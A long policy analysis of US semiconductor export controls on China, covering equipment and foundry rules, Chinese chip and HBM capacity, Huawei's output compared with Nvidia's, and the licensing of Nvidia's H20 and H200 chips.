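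For nine months after October 2022, Japanese toolmakers could still sell equipment that Japan would later control, and Dutch toolmakers had almost eleven months. Foundries can also use an announcement of future controls to decide what to buy before the controls take effect.

The December 2024 package extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). BIS set the limit at 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of memory stack, and every HBM product then in production exceeded it. A limit on total bandwidth would have been easier to avoid, because a chip designer could have used more, smaller stacks.

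That package remains the core of the American equipment controls. The November 2026 rule mainly covers foundries, remote access to data centres and exports to countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

### Servicing and spare parts

After they are sold, chipmaking machines still need replacement parts, software updates and regular adjustment, often by the manufacturer's own engineers. A government can therefore block each later shipment or service visit as well as the original sale, even for machines that a foundry bought legally before the rules existed.

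The December 2024 rules also cover software keys that unlock a machine or renew permission to use it. A key has the same classification as the equipment or software it unlocks. If a machine needs a new key every year and the key's classification requires a licence, the manufacturer still needs government permission to supply it long after delivering the machine.

Squire Patton Boggs lists several service requests that should make a supplier suspicious. One is a request to maintain a machine altered for more advanced work since its export. Another is a request from a new customer that shares senior managers with a company on the Entity List. A third is a request to service a machine that the supplier originally designed for a customer BIS has since listed. These checks target foundries that try to hide an upgrade or move their machines to a new company run by the same people.

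Suppliers such as ASML and Lam Research can also learn things from servicing that a delivery record doesn't show. An engineer who repairs an etching machine may be able to tell whether the factory is making older chips or advanced ones. BIS uses this in an exception that lets suppliers send certain older equipment to restricted factories that aren't making advanced chips. The suppliers must notify BIS before shipping, confirm the end use every year and monitor the installed machines.

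Withdrawing service from chipmaking equipment takes effect more slowly than disconnecting a cloud customer. A foundry with a stock of parts can keep its machines running for some time, and it can train its own technicians or take parts from other machines. If it expects a ban, it has a strong reason to prepare in these ways. The most complex machines are probably the hardest to maintain without the supplier, so withdrawing service gives more leverage over advanced lithography than over a simple cleaning tool.

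### Controlling what foundries make

China can also obtain advanced chips without owning advanced machines, by paying a foreign foundry to make its designs. Since October 2022, the foreign direct product rule has covered AI chips above a performance threshold when a foreign foundry makes them with American technology. TSMC therefore needed a licence to make such chips for China, but it first had to know which designs were above the threshold.

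In October 2024 the research company TechInsights took apart a Huawei accelerator, the Ascend 910B, and found a die (a piece of silicon cut from a wafer) that TSMC had made. US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. News reports linked the die to orders from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, though Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC had already made the dies by the time it stopped supplying Sophgo.

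The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced new rules for foundries three months later. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why the existing checks had not worked. BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limit. A customer could order a die just below 50 billion and have another company package it into a more powerful product. Some contracts also prevented the foundry from examining the design, and a design file doesn't always reveal how fast the finished chip will be.

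The January 2025 rule therefore reversed the burden of proof. A foundry or packaging company had to presume that any logic chip at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, was a controlled data-centre chip. It needed a licence unless it could overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

- The designer was "approved", meaning that BIS had reviewed it and put it on a list, or "authorised", meaning that it met criteria that include where it is headquartered.
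- The foundry packaged the chip itself and confirmed that it met the technical limits.
- A packaging company approved by BIS confirmed that the finished chip was below a transistor limit, normally 30 billion.

These tests use facts that the manufacturers can check. A foundry knows which process it used and can establish the transistor count with the packaging company. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that smaller designers without approved status had mainly used the exceptions based on the chip's characteristics. BIS had approved 24 packaging companies worldwide to make these checks, six of them Korean.

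The same article describes the evasion that BIS wanted to prevent. A Chinese company could set up a chip design firm in Southeast Asia, split its product into dies below the transistor limit and order them from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry. Two dies with 20 billion transistors each, for example, would pass separately but exceed the limit when combined.

The November 2026 rule closes both exceptions based on the chip's characteristics to designers in countries of concern, including China and Russia, and to those in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a foundry has to check the designer's location and its ultimate parent's headquarters separately. If either is in one of these countries, the designer generally has to be approved or authorised.

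BIS also requires foundries to get a licence before sending chips in the controlled data-centre category anywhere in the world if the chips' designer is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers headquartered in some friendly countries, including Israel, cannot qualify as authorised and need BIS approval.

The change makes the control harder to evade but much less precise. The 16/14-nanometre generation is about ten years old, and manufacturers use it and its successors to make chips for phones, televisions and cars. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that TSMC will halt some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains a US licence. Most Chinese designers would have only 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced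 packaging.

The effects may extend beyond China. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC also held shipments for designers elsewhere while it checked their compliance. The number of shipments and the length of the delay are not known, and TSMC has said only that it will comply with the rules where they apply.

A designer in Singapore may now have to prove its identity to BIS, even if it makes a harmless phone chip that any foundry could test. A Chinese company could still evade the controls by concealing its ownership of a designer in an eligible country, because transistor limits do not apply to chips from authorised designers.

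## How well the equipment controls on China have held since 2022

China can now make 7-nanometre-class processors, high-bandwidth memory and immersion lithography machines, despite American efforts to prevent it. But it makes all three in small quantities, and many of the chips don't work. Quantity matters most for AI because a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of accelerators, so the controls can still succeed if they keep these technologies scarce and expensive in China.

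### How many advanced chips SMIC can make

SMIC's most advanced process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips, fits 224 million. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on N+3 found that SMIC had improved density but still trailed foreign rivals significantly in efficiency. Density is a better guide to SMIC's newest processes than the "5-nanometre-class" label that some accounts give them. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to increase density by only about 20%, and TSMC to keep its twofold lead through 2030.

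Estimates of China's capacity to make advanced chips differ by more than a factor of two. MForum.ru's *Китай нарастит производство передовых чипов в 5 раз за 2 года?* (2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report that China could process about 20,000 wafers a month at 7 and 5 nanometres in early 2026, and planned to reach 100,000 within two years and 500,000 by 2030. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, puts SMIC's capacity alone at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and calls this conservative. That estimate looks high beside Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), which puts 2025 capacity for everything at 22 nanometres and below at 30,000 to 50,000.

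A second Chinese foundry may soon add a little more 7-nanometre capacity. CNews' *Китайский гигант микроэлектроники запускает выпуск ИИ-чипов на новом техпроцессе* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Hua Hong's subsidiary Huali was preparing a 7-nanometre line in Shanghai with help from Huawei and aimed to make a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Reuters could not find out what share of the line's chips worked or who had supplied most of the machines.

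That share, the yield, depends heavily on the size of the chip. If defects fall at random across a wafer:

share of dies that work = e<sup>−D × A</sup>

Here D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. MForum.ru repeats a rumour that only 30% of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips work, without specifying which chips. Suppose the rumour refers to the die in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main accelerator in 2025, which measures about 665 square millimetres. D would then be about 0.18, and on the same process 48% of dies would work at 400 square millimetres and 83% at 100, roughly the size of a phone processor.

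Huawei has moved to smaller dies, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason. The 910C has two dies of 665 square millimetres, while its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. Under the assumptions above, a standard 300-millimetre wafer would provide enough working dies for about 12 of the older accelerators or 34 of the newer ones. Even 20,000 wafers a month, the lowest estimate, would be enough for almost 3 million 910Cs or about 8 million 950s a year, before packaging losses.

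SMIC also makes phone chips and serves other designers, so Huawei cannot have all of its capacity. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design ability. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck for Huawei by the end of 2025. Both may be right if, as MForum.ru expects, the state decides who gets the wafers and Huawei is the largest customer. Smaller designers could then be short of wafers while Huawei is short of something else.

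Cost is less certain than capacity. The Insider's *Китай впервые начал серийное производство отечественных DUV-литографов, поставку которых запрещают США* quotes an unnamed industry expert who says SMIC's extra manufacturing steps make such chips several times more expensive than those made with EUV. SMIC has not published a cost per working chip that could confirm this.

### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

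The estimates of how many Ascend accelerators Huawei makes agree fairly well for 2025 and very poorly for 2026:

| Year | Ascend accelerators | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 507,000 | Patel and colleagues |
| 2025 | 805,000 | Patel and colleagues |
| 2025 | 800,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | About 300,000 without foreign memory, as forecast in September 2025 | Patel and colleagues |
| 2026 | 1.5 million | Epoch AI |

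Patel and colleagues reject another reported figure of 200,000 as far too low. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 matches Huawei's expectations, as reported by the Wall Street Journal. It also roughly fits an unconfirmed Bloomberg report, carried in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, that Huawei planned to double production of its leading accelerator in 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make about 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, only four times as many as Huawei, but Nvidia's are far more powerful. Nvidia's B300 can perform 13.5 quadrillion operations per second at 4-bit precision, against 2 quadrillion for Huawei's Ascend 950. At 8-bit precision, the 950 is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much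 computing power as Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, the figure is no more than 6%.

These comparisons use rated speeds, which can mislead in either direction. Huawei's software is less mature, so its chips probably spend more time idle, but Huawei connects 384 accelerators into one high-speed system, compared with Nvidia's 72. The gap is also smaller per dollar. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for the better version of the 950 and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, Nvidia offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. For work that depends mainly on bandwidth, such as generating a long answer one word at a time, a Chinese buyer's disadvantage might be much smaller than the gap in rated speed.

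Huawei has published an ambitious plan for catching up. At its September 2026 conference, it brought forward the training version of its next accelerator, the Ascend 960, by nine months (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). It also admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, because Nvidia keeps improving too.

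Huawei's longer-term plan avoids the need for EUV by stacking layers of logic, a method it calls LogicFolding. The company already uses the method in a phone processor and expects it to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Epoch AI doesn't expect an Ascend chip with stacked logic until 2030, and Nvidia reportedly plans to stack denser layers in 2028.

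### High-bandwidth memory as the bottleneck

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI conclude that high-bandwidth memory (HBM), rather than logic, limits Huawei's output. Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT, China's leading memory maker, would produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. Each Huawei 910C chip needs eight stacks, so this would be enough for around 250,000 chips.

Epoch AI's later estimate shows how Huawei got to 1.5 million anyway:

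| Accelerator | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory, probably similar to the type used in phones |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | HBM left over from a Samsung stockpile or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, another Chinese company |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Domestic HBM supports only 240,000 accelerators, about as forecast. But half of Huawei's accelerators now use no HBM. The 950PR has less than half the memory bandwidth of the 950DT, so Huawei intends it for the stage of inference when a model reads the user's request, which needs more arithmetic and less data movement. Another third of the year's accelerators still rely on foreign HBM. Epoch AI estimates that domestic HBM alone would keep Huawei's computing output at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

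CXMT has enough ordinary memory chips but struggles to stack them. *80% брака. Китайцы сами освоили выпуск передовой памяти HBM3* (2026), which draws on the Korean newspaper Chosun, reports that a CXMT stack may have about 3,000 vertical connections, and one fault can ruin the whole stack. Only 25% to 30% of its eight-layer HBM3 stacks work at first, and about 70% of those pass the final tests, so the overall yield is 18% to 21%.

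CXMT has since moved on to the next generation, HBM3E. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* carries an October 2026 Reuters report that CXMT's yields were 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's product performed more like HBM3. CXMT planned to begin limited production anyway, because Chinese chip designers were so short of memory that some paid several times the normal price through unofficial channels. Huawei and three other Chinese designers had raised their accelerator prices by 20% to 50%.

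CXMT's yields could improve faster than these figures suggest. If each layer of an eight-layer stack had the same chance of success, a total yield of 30% would imply 86% per layer, and 70% would imply 96%. A gain of ten percentage points per layer would therefore more than double CXMT's output of working stacks from the same number of wafers. Such a gain doesn't necessarily require a machine that China cannot buy. Patel and colleagues note that CXMT could still get tools from Japan for making the vertical connections, and that older stacking machines work, though more slowly. Mass production is possible in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

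More memory alone would not close Huawei's gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, assuming that Huawei has only domestic supplies. But Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte would rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Because these two advantages multiply, Huawei's output of computing power in 2028 would still be only about 1% of Nvidia's.

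### Stockpiles and leaks

Much of Huawei's production before 2026 is weak evidence about Chinese manufacturing, because the company had obtained foreign parts in bulk. Patel and colleagues estimate that it received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. With two dies in each 910C and one in the older 910B, that would have been enough for every Ascend chip Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025, although SMIC supplied some of the dies.

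Huawei obtained high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a similar way, but mostly while it was still legal. The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China that month, enough for 875,000 Ascend 910C chips, which is more than Huawei's total Ascend output the following year. China's total stockpile was about 13 million stacks. After the deadline, some HBM reached China inside non-functional chips used only to carry it across the border, though SemiAnalysis, which exposed the scheme, believes this route has since closed.

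Chinese companies also stockpiled machines, placing rush orders with Japanese and Dutch suppliers before those countries could match new American controls. In some cases the countries never matched them. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 and spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. CXMT bought several years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected the United States to put it on the Entity List, which had not happened by September 2025. According to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), CXMT and the flash-memory maker YMTC own enough ASML DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a new ban on sales would barely affect their growth until about 2029.

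Other purchases remain legal because the rules depend on what a factory makes. ASML may sell its NXT:1980 immersion machine to many Chinese plants, including some of SMIC's, although it can make 7-nanometre chips. Patel and colleagues add that Huawei has its own network of factories, not all of them under export controls, and a growing number of shell companies. A government that restricts one plant therefore has to watch others with the same owner or engineers. Restricted tools may also reach China through third countries, since Japan and the Netherlands do not control re-exports as the United States does.

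Components are even harder to control. Chinese toolmakers need valves, vacuum chambers, lasers and optics, some of which come from countries with no matching rules. Patel and colleagues cite VAT Group, a Swiss supplier of vacuum parts, as an example. Controls on finished machines could increase Chinese demand for such parts by giving local firms more reason to build the machines themselves.

ASML still earns billions of euros a year from China under the controls. In 2025, China provided 33% of its €32.7 billion revenue, or about €10.8 billion, according to IO+. ASML expects China's share to be about 20% in 2026. Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, applies that share to total sales, which ASML forecasts at €44 to €45 billion, so China would still spend about €9 billion. Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is 'Pretty Low'*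 (2026) applies it only to machine sales, which would make the amount smaller. If Zhang's reading is right, China's share is falling mostly because ASML's sales are growing elsewhere. In the third quarter, China accounted for 23% of equipment sales, or about €1.9 billion, according to Tom's Hardware.

These sales also give the Netherlands and its allies some continuing leverage, because ASML services the machines it has sold. IO+ reports that yields at Chinese factories would start to decline within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped servicing the machines.

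### China's own lithography machines

A Chinese alternative to ASML's DUV machines now exists in very small numbers. *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, a July 2026 Reuters report published in the Straits Times, identifies the manufacturer as Aishengna, a state-owned Shanghai company founded in August 2023. Aishengna combined teams from the established toolmaker SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a company linked to Huawei. It planned to make about five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

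DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that Aishengna had delivered its first five lithography machines and that factories were testing them at 28 nanometres. ASML sold 45 immersion machines in the third quarter of 2026, so Aishengna's target for all of 2027 equals about six weeks of ASML's sales. A Chinese foundry could in principle use Aishengna's machine to make 7-nanometre chips through repeated patterning, but Reuters' source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

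SMEE's history is a reason for caution. The expert quoted by The Insider says the company has promised a 28-nanometre machine "in half a year" for about ten years, while its best product in series production was a 90-nanometre machine. That machine reportedly worked so badly that Chinese factories kept buying from ASML. So before Aishengna's deliveries, China's domestic share of new immersion lithography machines was close to zero. The share is probably higher for simpler equipment, such as cleaning tools, so an average across all equipment would hide the step where China depends most on foreign suppliers.

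China is much further behind in EUV. In December 2025 Reuters reported that engineers in Shenzhen, including former ASML staff, had completed an EUV prototype early that year. According to Jacobs's summary of the report in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, the prototype filled most of a factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not made a working chip. The team had used parts from older ASML, Nikon and Canon machines, some bought at online auctions. Chinese mirrors still lagged behind those Zeiss makes for ASML. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

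Since then, little has emerged that outsiders can check. In October 2026 a senior Huawei executive, Richard Yu, confirmed that China was developing EUV machines but gave no date. The same month, The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* reported that a Chinese start-up had exhibited an EUV light source but had not turned it on. The company claimed more than 15 watts, over 100 hours of continuous operation and 90% domestic components for the source.

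ASML's experience shows how much work remains after a prototype produces light. It shipped its first EUV demonstration machines to research centres in 2006, but chipmakers did not begin volume production with EUV until 2018 and 2019. Power was one of the main obstacles, because a weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer. Early versions of ASML's production model had 125 to 150 watts, far too little for high-volume manufacturing, and ASML then raised the power to 250. At the Chinese source's 15 watts, an exposure would take about 17 times as long as at 250. The real gap may be larger, since the start-up seems to have measured power where the light originates, while ASML measures it after mirrors have collected and focused the beam.

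Power is also only one requirement. A foundry runs its machines day and night for years, far longer than 100 hours. The mirrors must stay clean while the source vaporises tin nearby, and every layer must line up with those beneath it. Someone then has to build dozens of identical machines and train people to repair them.

China may need less time than ASML did, since it knows the design works and has people who have built it before. In 2025 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said China would need "many, many years" to reach the stage the Shenzhen team had apparently already reached. But even if the prototype produces a working chip by 2030, volume production would come later.

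### Whether the controls delay China or speed it up

Chip and memory shortages in China support the view that the controls have delayed its high-volume production by years. Huawei cannot fill all its orders, and CXMT is starting production of a memory chip even though it expects to discard most of the output. According to Patel and colleagues, Beijing asked Washington in trade talks to relax the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. This suggests that Chinese officials saw memory as the most urgent problem. SemiAnalysis calculates that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910C chips in 2026 if it had enough HBM for every die SMIC could supply.

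That calculation probably overstates the loss. It compares 5 million with an expected output of 300,000, but Huawei seems to be making 1.5 million, even if half have slower memory. It also removes the limit on HBM while leaving everything else unchanged, including the American restrictions on Nvidia's chips, which give Huawei many of its customers. If Chinese companies could have bought any accelerator, they might have bought far more chips from Nvidia and fewer from Huawei. China would then have had more computing power but a smaller chip industry.

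The limit on SMIC's transistor density predates the October 2022 rules, since the Netherlands has withheld EUV machines since 2019 and TSMC had to stop supplying Huawei in 2020. The main additional effects of the 2022 rules have been on the number of factories China could equip and, since December 2024, on memory. Even without any controls, SMIC would have had immature processes and lower yields than TSMC. Attributing China's entire lag behind TSMC to the 2022 rules would therefore greatly overstate their effect.

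The opposing case is that the controls help fund China's domestic alternatives by sending more business to its chipmakers. SMIC used only 68% of its capacity in early 2023 and was discounting its wafers. By the second quarter of 2026 it used 93.7% and was raising prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026), which attributes most of the change to export controls. Chinese technology executives in a Bloomberg Intelligence survey planned to spend 46% of their accelerator budgets on local chips over the next year, up from 30%. SMIC's third-quarter profit more than doubled from a year earlier, according to Ma (2026), *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*. The article, published in the state-run Global Times, cites industry observers who call the shift to domestic chips irreversible. These profits can pay for research that no foundry would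 have funded while it could send its customers' hardest designs to Taiwan.

SMIC's results are weaker evidence than they seem. Its co-chief executive said second-quarter demand came mostly from AI-related chips other than processors, such as power-management parts, and many of those don't need an advanced process. Controls on accelerators also bring SMIC customers, while controls on equipment limit how many it can serve. Rising profits could therefore show that the accelerator controls help SMIC without showing that the equipment controls do.

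ASML's executives make a similar argument about machines. Roger Dassen, its finance chief, says that tightening DUV restrictions through the proposed MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development. Fouquet agrees that losing access gives China "a lot more motivation", but he also considers major Chinese competition unlikely and says it has "a very, very long way to go". ASML has an interest in the first claim because it earns billions of euros from the sales such a bill would stop, and in the second whenever it speaks to investors. Both claims can be true if the controls shorten a very long process by a few years.

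The timing of Chinese projects gives some support to both sides. SMEE had been trying to build a 28-nanometre machine for years before 2022, so China clearly wanted independence even without being refused anything. Yet Aishengna was founded ten months after the October 2022 rules, and its first machines followed within three years. Jacobs describes the EUV project as part of a six-year national initiative. If those six years ended with the prototype, the project began around 2019, when the Dutch licence lapsed. That would fit the view that refusals prompt serious investment, but it would not show whether the 2022 rules increased that investment.

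Comparing types of equipment would give better evidence of whether the controls have sped up China's switch to domestic tools. If Chinese toolmakers have gained customers faster in categories under export control than in similar categories without controls, the controls have probably accelerated the switch. If they have gained equally in both, government subsidies and ordinary learning explain more of the gains than the controls do. The figures would need to separate advanced production lines from older ones and count only machines in regular use, because a factory can buy a domestic tool to satisfy officials and leave it idle. Beijing's target of getting 70% of silicon wafers from domestic suppliers would not help, since it covers materials rather than machines.

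Chinese factories' purchases would also indicate how much leverage remains. As long as they buy ASML's machines whenever the rules allow, they evidently don't consider the domestic ones adequate, and a threat to withhold sales or servicing still has force. If SMIC or CXMT began to choose Aishengna's machines for advanced lines while ASML's were available at a similar price, that leverage would be nearly gone.

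The evidence so far suggests that the controls will delay China until at least about 2028, and it is stronger for EUV than for memory or DUV. Epoch AI's forecasts offer a way to check this. If Huawei has run out of foreign HBM by 2028 and still produces only about 1% of Nvidia's computing power, the controls will have held for most of a decade in the respect that matters most for AI. If it produces several times that share using Chinese memory and more Chinese-made machines, the bottleneck will have lasted only about four years after the United States restricted HBM.

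## Export controls on accelerator chips

Chinese companies that cannot get enough of Huawei's chips have a strong reason to buy American ones. Since 2022 the United States has tried to control how good those American chips can be, mainly by limiting their speed. It has changed the limits several times, at first because Nvidia kept designing products just below them, and later because the Trump administration wanted to allow more sales.

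### How BIS decides which chips to control

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rates a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. If the formats give different scores, the highest one counts, so a manufacturer can't lower a chip's score by quoting its speed in another format. BIS also ignores the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros, though manufacturers often include it in their advertised figures.

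Chipmakers could easily avoid a limit on TPP alone by selling several small chips in place of a large one. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. An H100 cut to a quarter of its size would have a TPP of only about 4,000 but the same density.

Since October 2023, BIS has put a data-centre chip in its most restricted category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The quarter-sized H100 would still be in that category. A lower category covers some weaker chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 if the density is at least 3.2.

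Neither measure takes account of memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory. When a language model writes an answer for one user, the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each word or part of a word:

maximum words per second ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the parameters

An H100, with a bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes per second, could produce at most about 48 words a second when running a model with 70 gigabytes of parameters. Nvidia built a chip for China that has far less computing speed but more bandwidth, so it could do better at this task.

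### Chips designed to stay below the limits

Nvidia's published specifications show what it changed in each product for the Chinese market:

| Chip | TPP | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 | Restricted since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Restricted since 2022 |
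| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Licences considered case by case since January 2026 |

The October 2022 rule applied only to chips that exceeded both a limit on computing speed and a limit of 600 gigabytes per second on links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links of the A100 and H100, kept their computing speed, and sold the slower-linked versions as the A800 and H800. Slower links make it harder to train one model on many chips, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but good engineers can work around much of the problem. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

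A year later, BIS dropped the limit on links and introduced the density test, which ended sales of both chips. It also restricted sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and extended the controls to the Middle East, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP just under 2,400 and a density of about 2.9. It has 15% of the H100's computing speed but more memory bandwidth, so it could generate up to 57 words a second in the example above. This made the H20 poor for training but good for inference, which takes up a growing share of the industry's compute. Each time BIS restricted a feature, Nvidia cut that feature and kept the ones its customers valued most.

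### The H20 ban and its reversal

BIS can also restrict a chip by writing to its manufacturer, without amending the published limits. It did this with the A100 and H100 in August 2022 and with the H20 in April 2025, when it told Nvidia that the company needed a licence for any chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. The H20 restriction took effect without a grace period, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the chip had no other buyers.

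The ban lasted about three months. In July 2025 Nvidia said the US government had assured it of licences and that it hoped to start deliveries soon, as Liberal.gr's *CNBC* reported. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales in China, which gave Washington a financial interest in the exports it was supposed to restrain.

Chinese regulators then made most of the deal irrelevant by discouraging Chinese firms from buying the H20. They also summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, which the company denied. By October, Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*.

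### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. BIS had presumed that it would refuse license applications for such chips, but it now considers them case by case if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X barely qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, but Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, does not.

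The bandwidth limit addresses the weakness the H20 exposed. It covers all the memory a chip uses, including memory outside the chip's package, so a designer cannot get under the limit by moving some memory off the package.

An applicant has to meet several other conditions:

- **Supply:** The exports must not delay any American customer's order or use foundry capacity needed for American customers.
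- **Volume:** The computing power exported to China and Macau in a given model must not exceed 50% of what US customers have received in that model since its launch.
- **Testing:** An independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States must check a sample from every shipment before export.
- **Customers:** The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the applicant must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other countries.
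- **Models:** A buyer that rents out the chips must not pass on the weights of models trained on them to anyone undisclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees.

The volume condition caps a seller's exports of a chip model to China at 50% of its US sales of that model. This makes it pointless to design a chip only for China, because a model with no US buyers has an allowance of zero. A chip that sells well in the United States can go to China in larger numbers.

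Only exports from the United States qualify for the new policy. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States before sending them to China. This lets an American laboratory test them and lets the government charge a 25% tariff when they enter the United States. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government chose an import tariff this time.

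The rule treats a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries more strictly than its offices at home. BIS still presumes it will refuse an application to send an H200 to a Chinese firm's data centre in Malaysia, but will consider one for the same firm's data centre in Shanghai.

### What the US approved and what China let in

Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licensing figures in November 2026 using his powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, sellers asked to ship 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs to Chinese companies and got permission for 879,000, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. To send all 3.4 million under the volume cap, they would have needed to supply 6.8 million of the same models to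 American customers.

The approvals were very large compared with Chinese production. An H200 computes as fast as an H100, so 879,000 of them would provide about as much computing power as the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Almost a third of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, questioned whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the risks. The department replied that the January rule contains significant security requirements.

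But few of the chips reached mainland China. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very small. Beijing was limiting imports to encourage companies to use domestic processors. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. The two companies had to keep most of their allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips each, outside the mainland.

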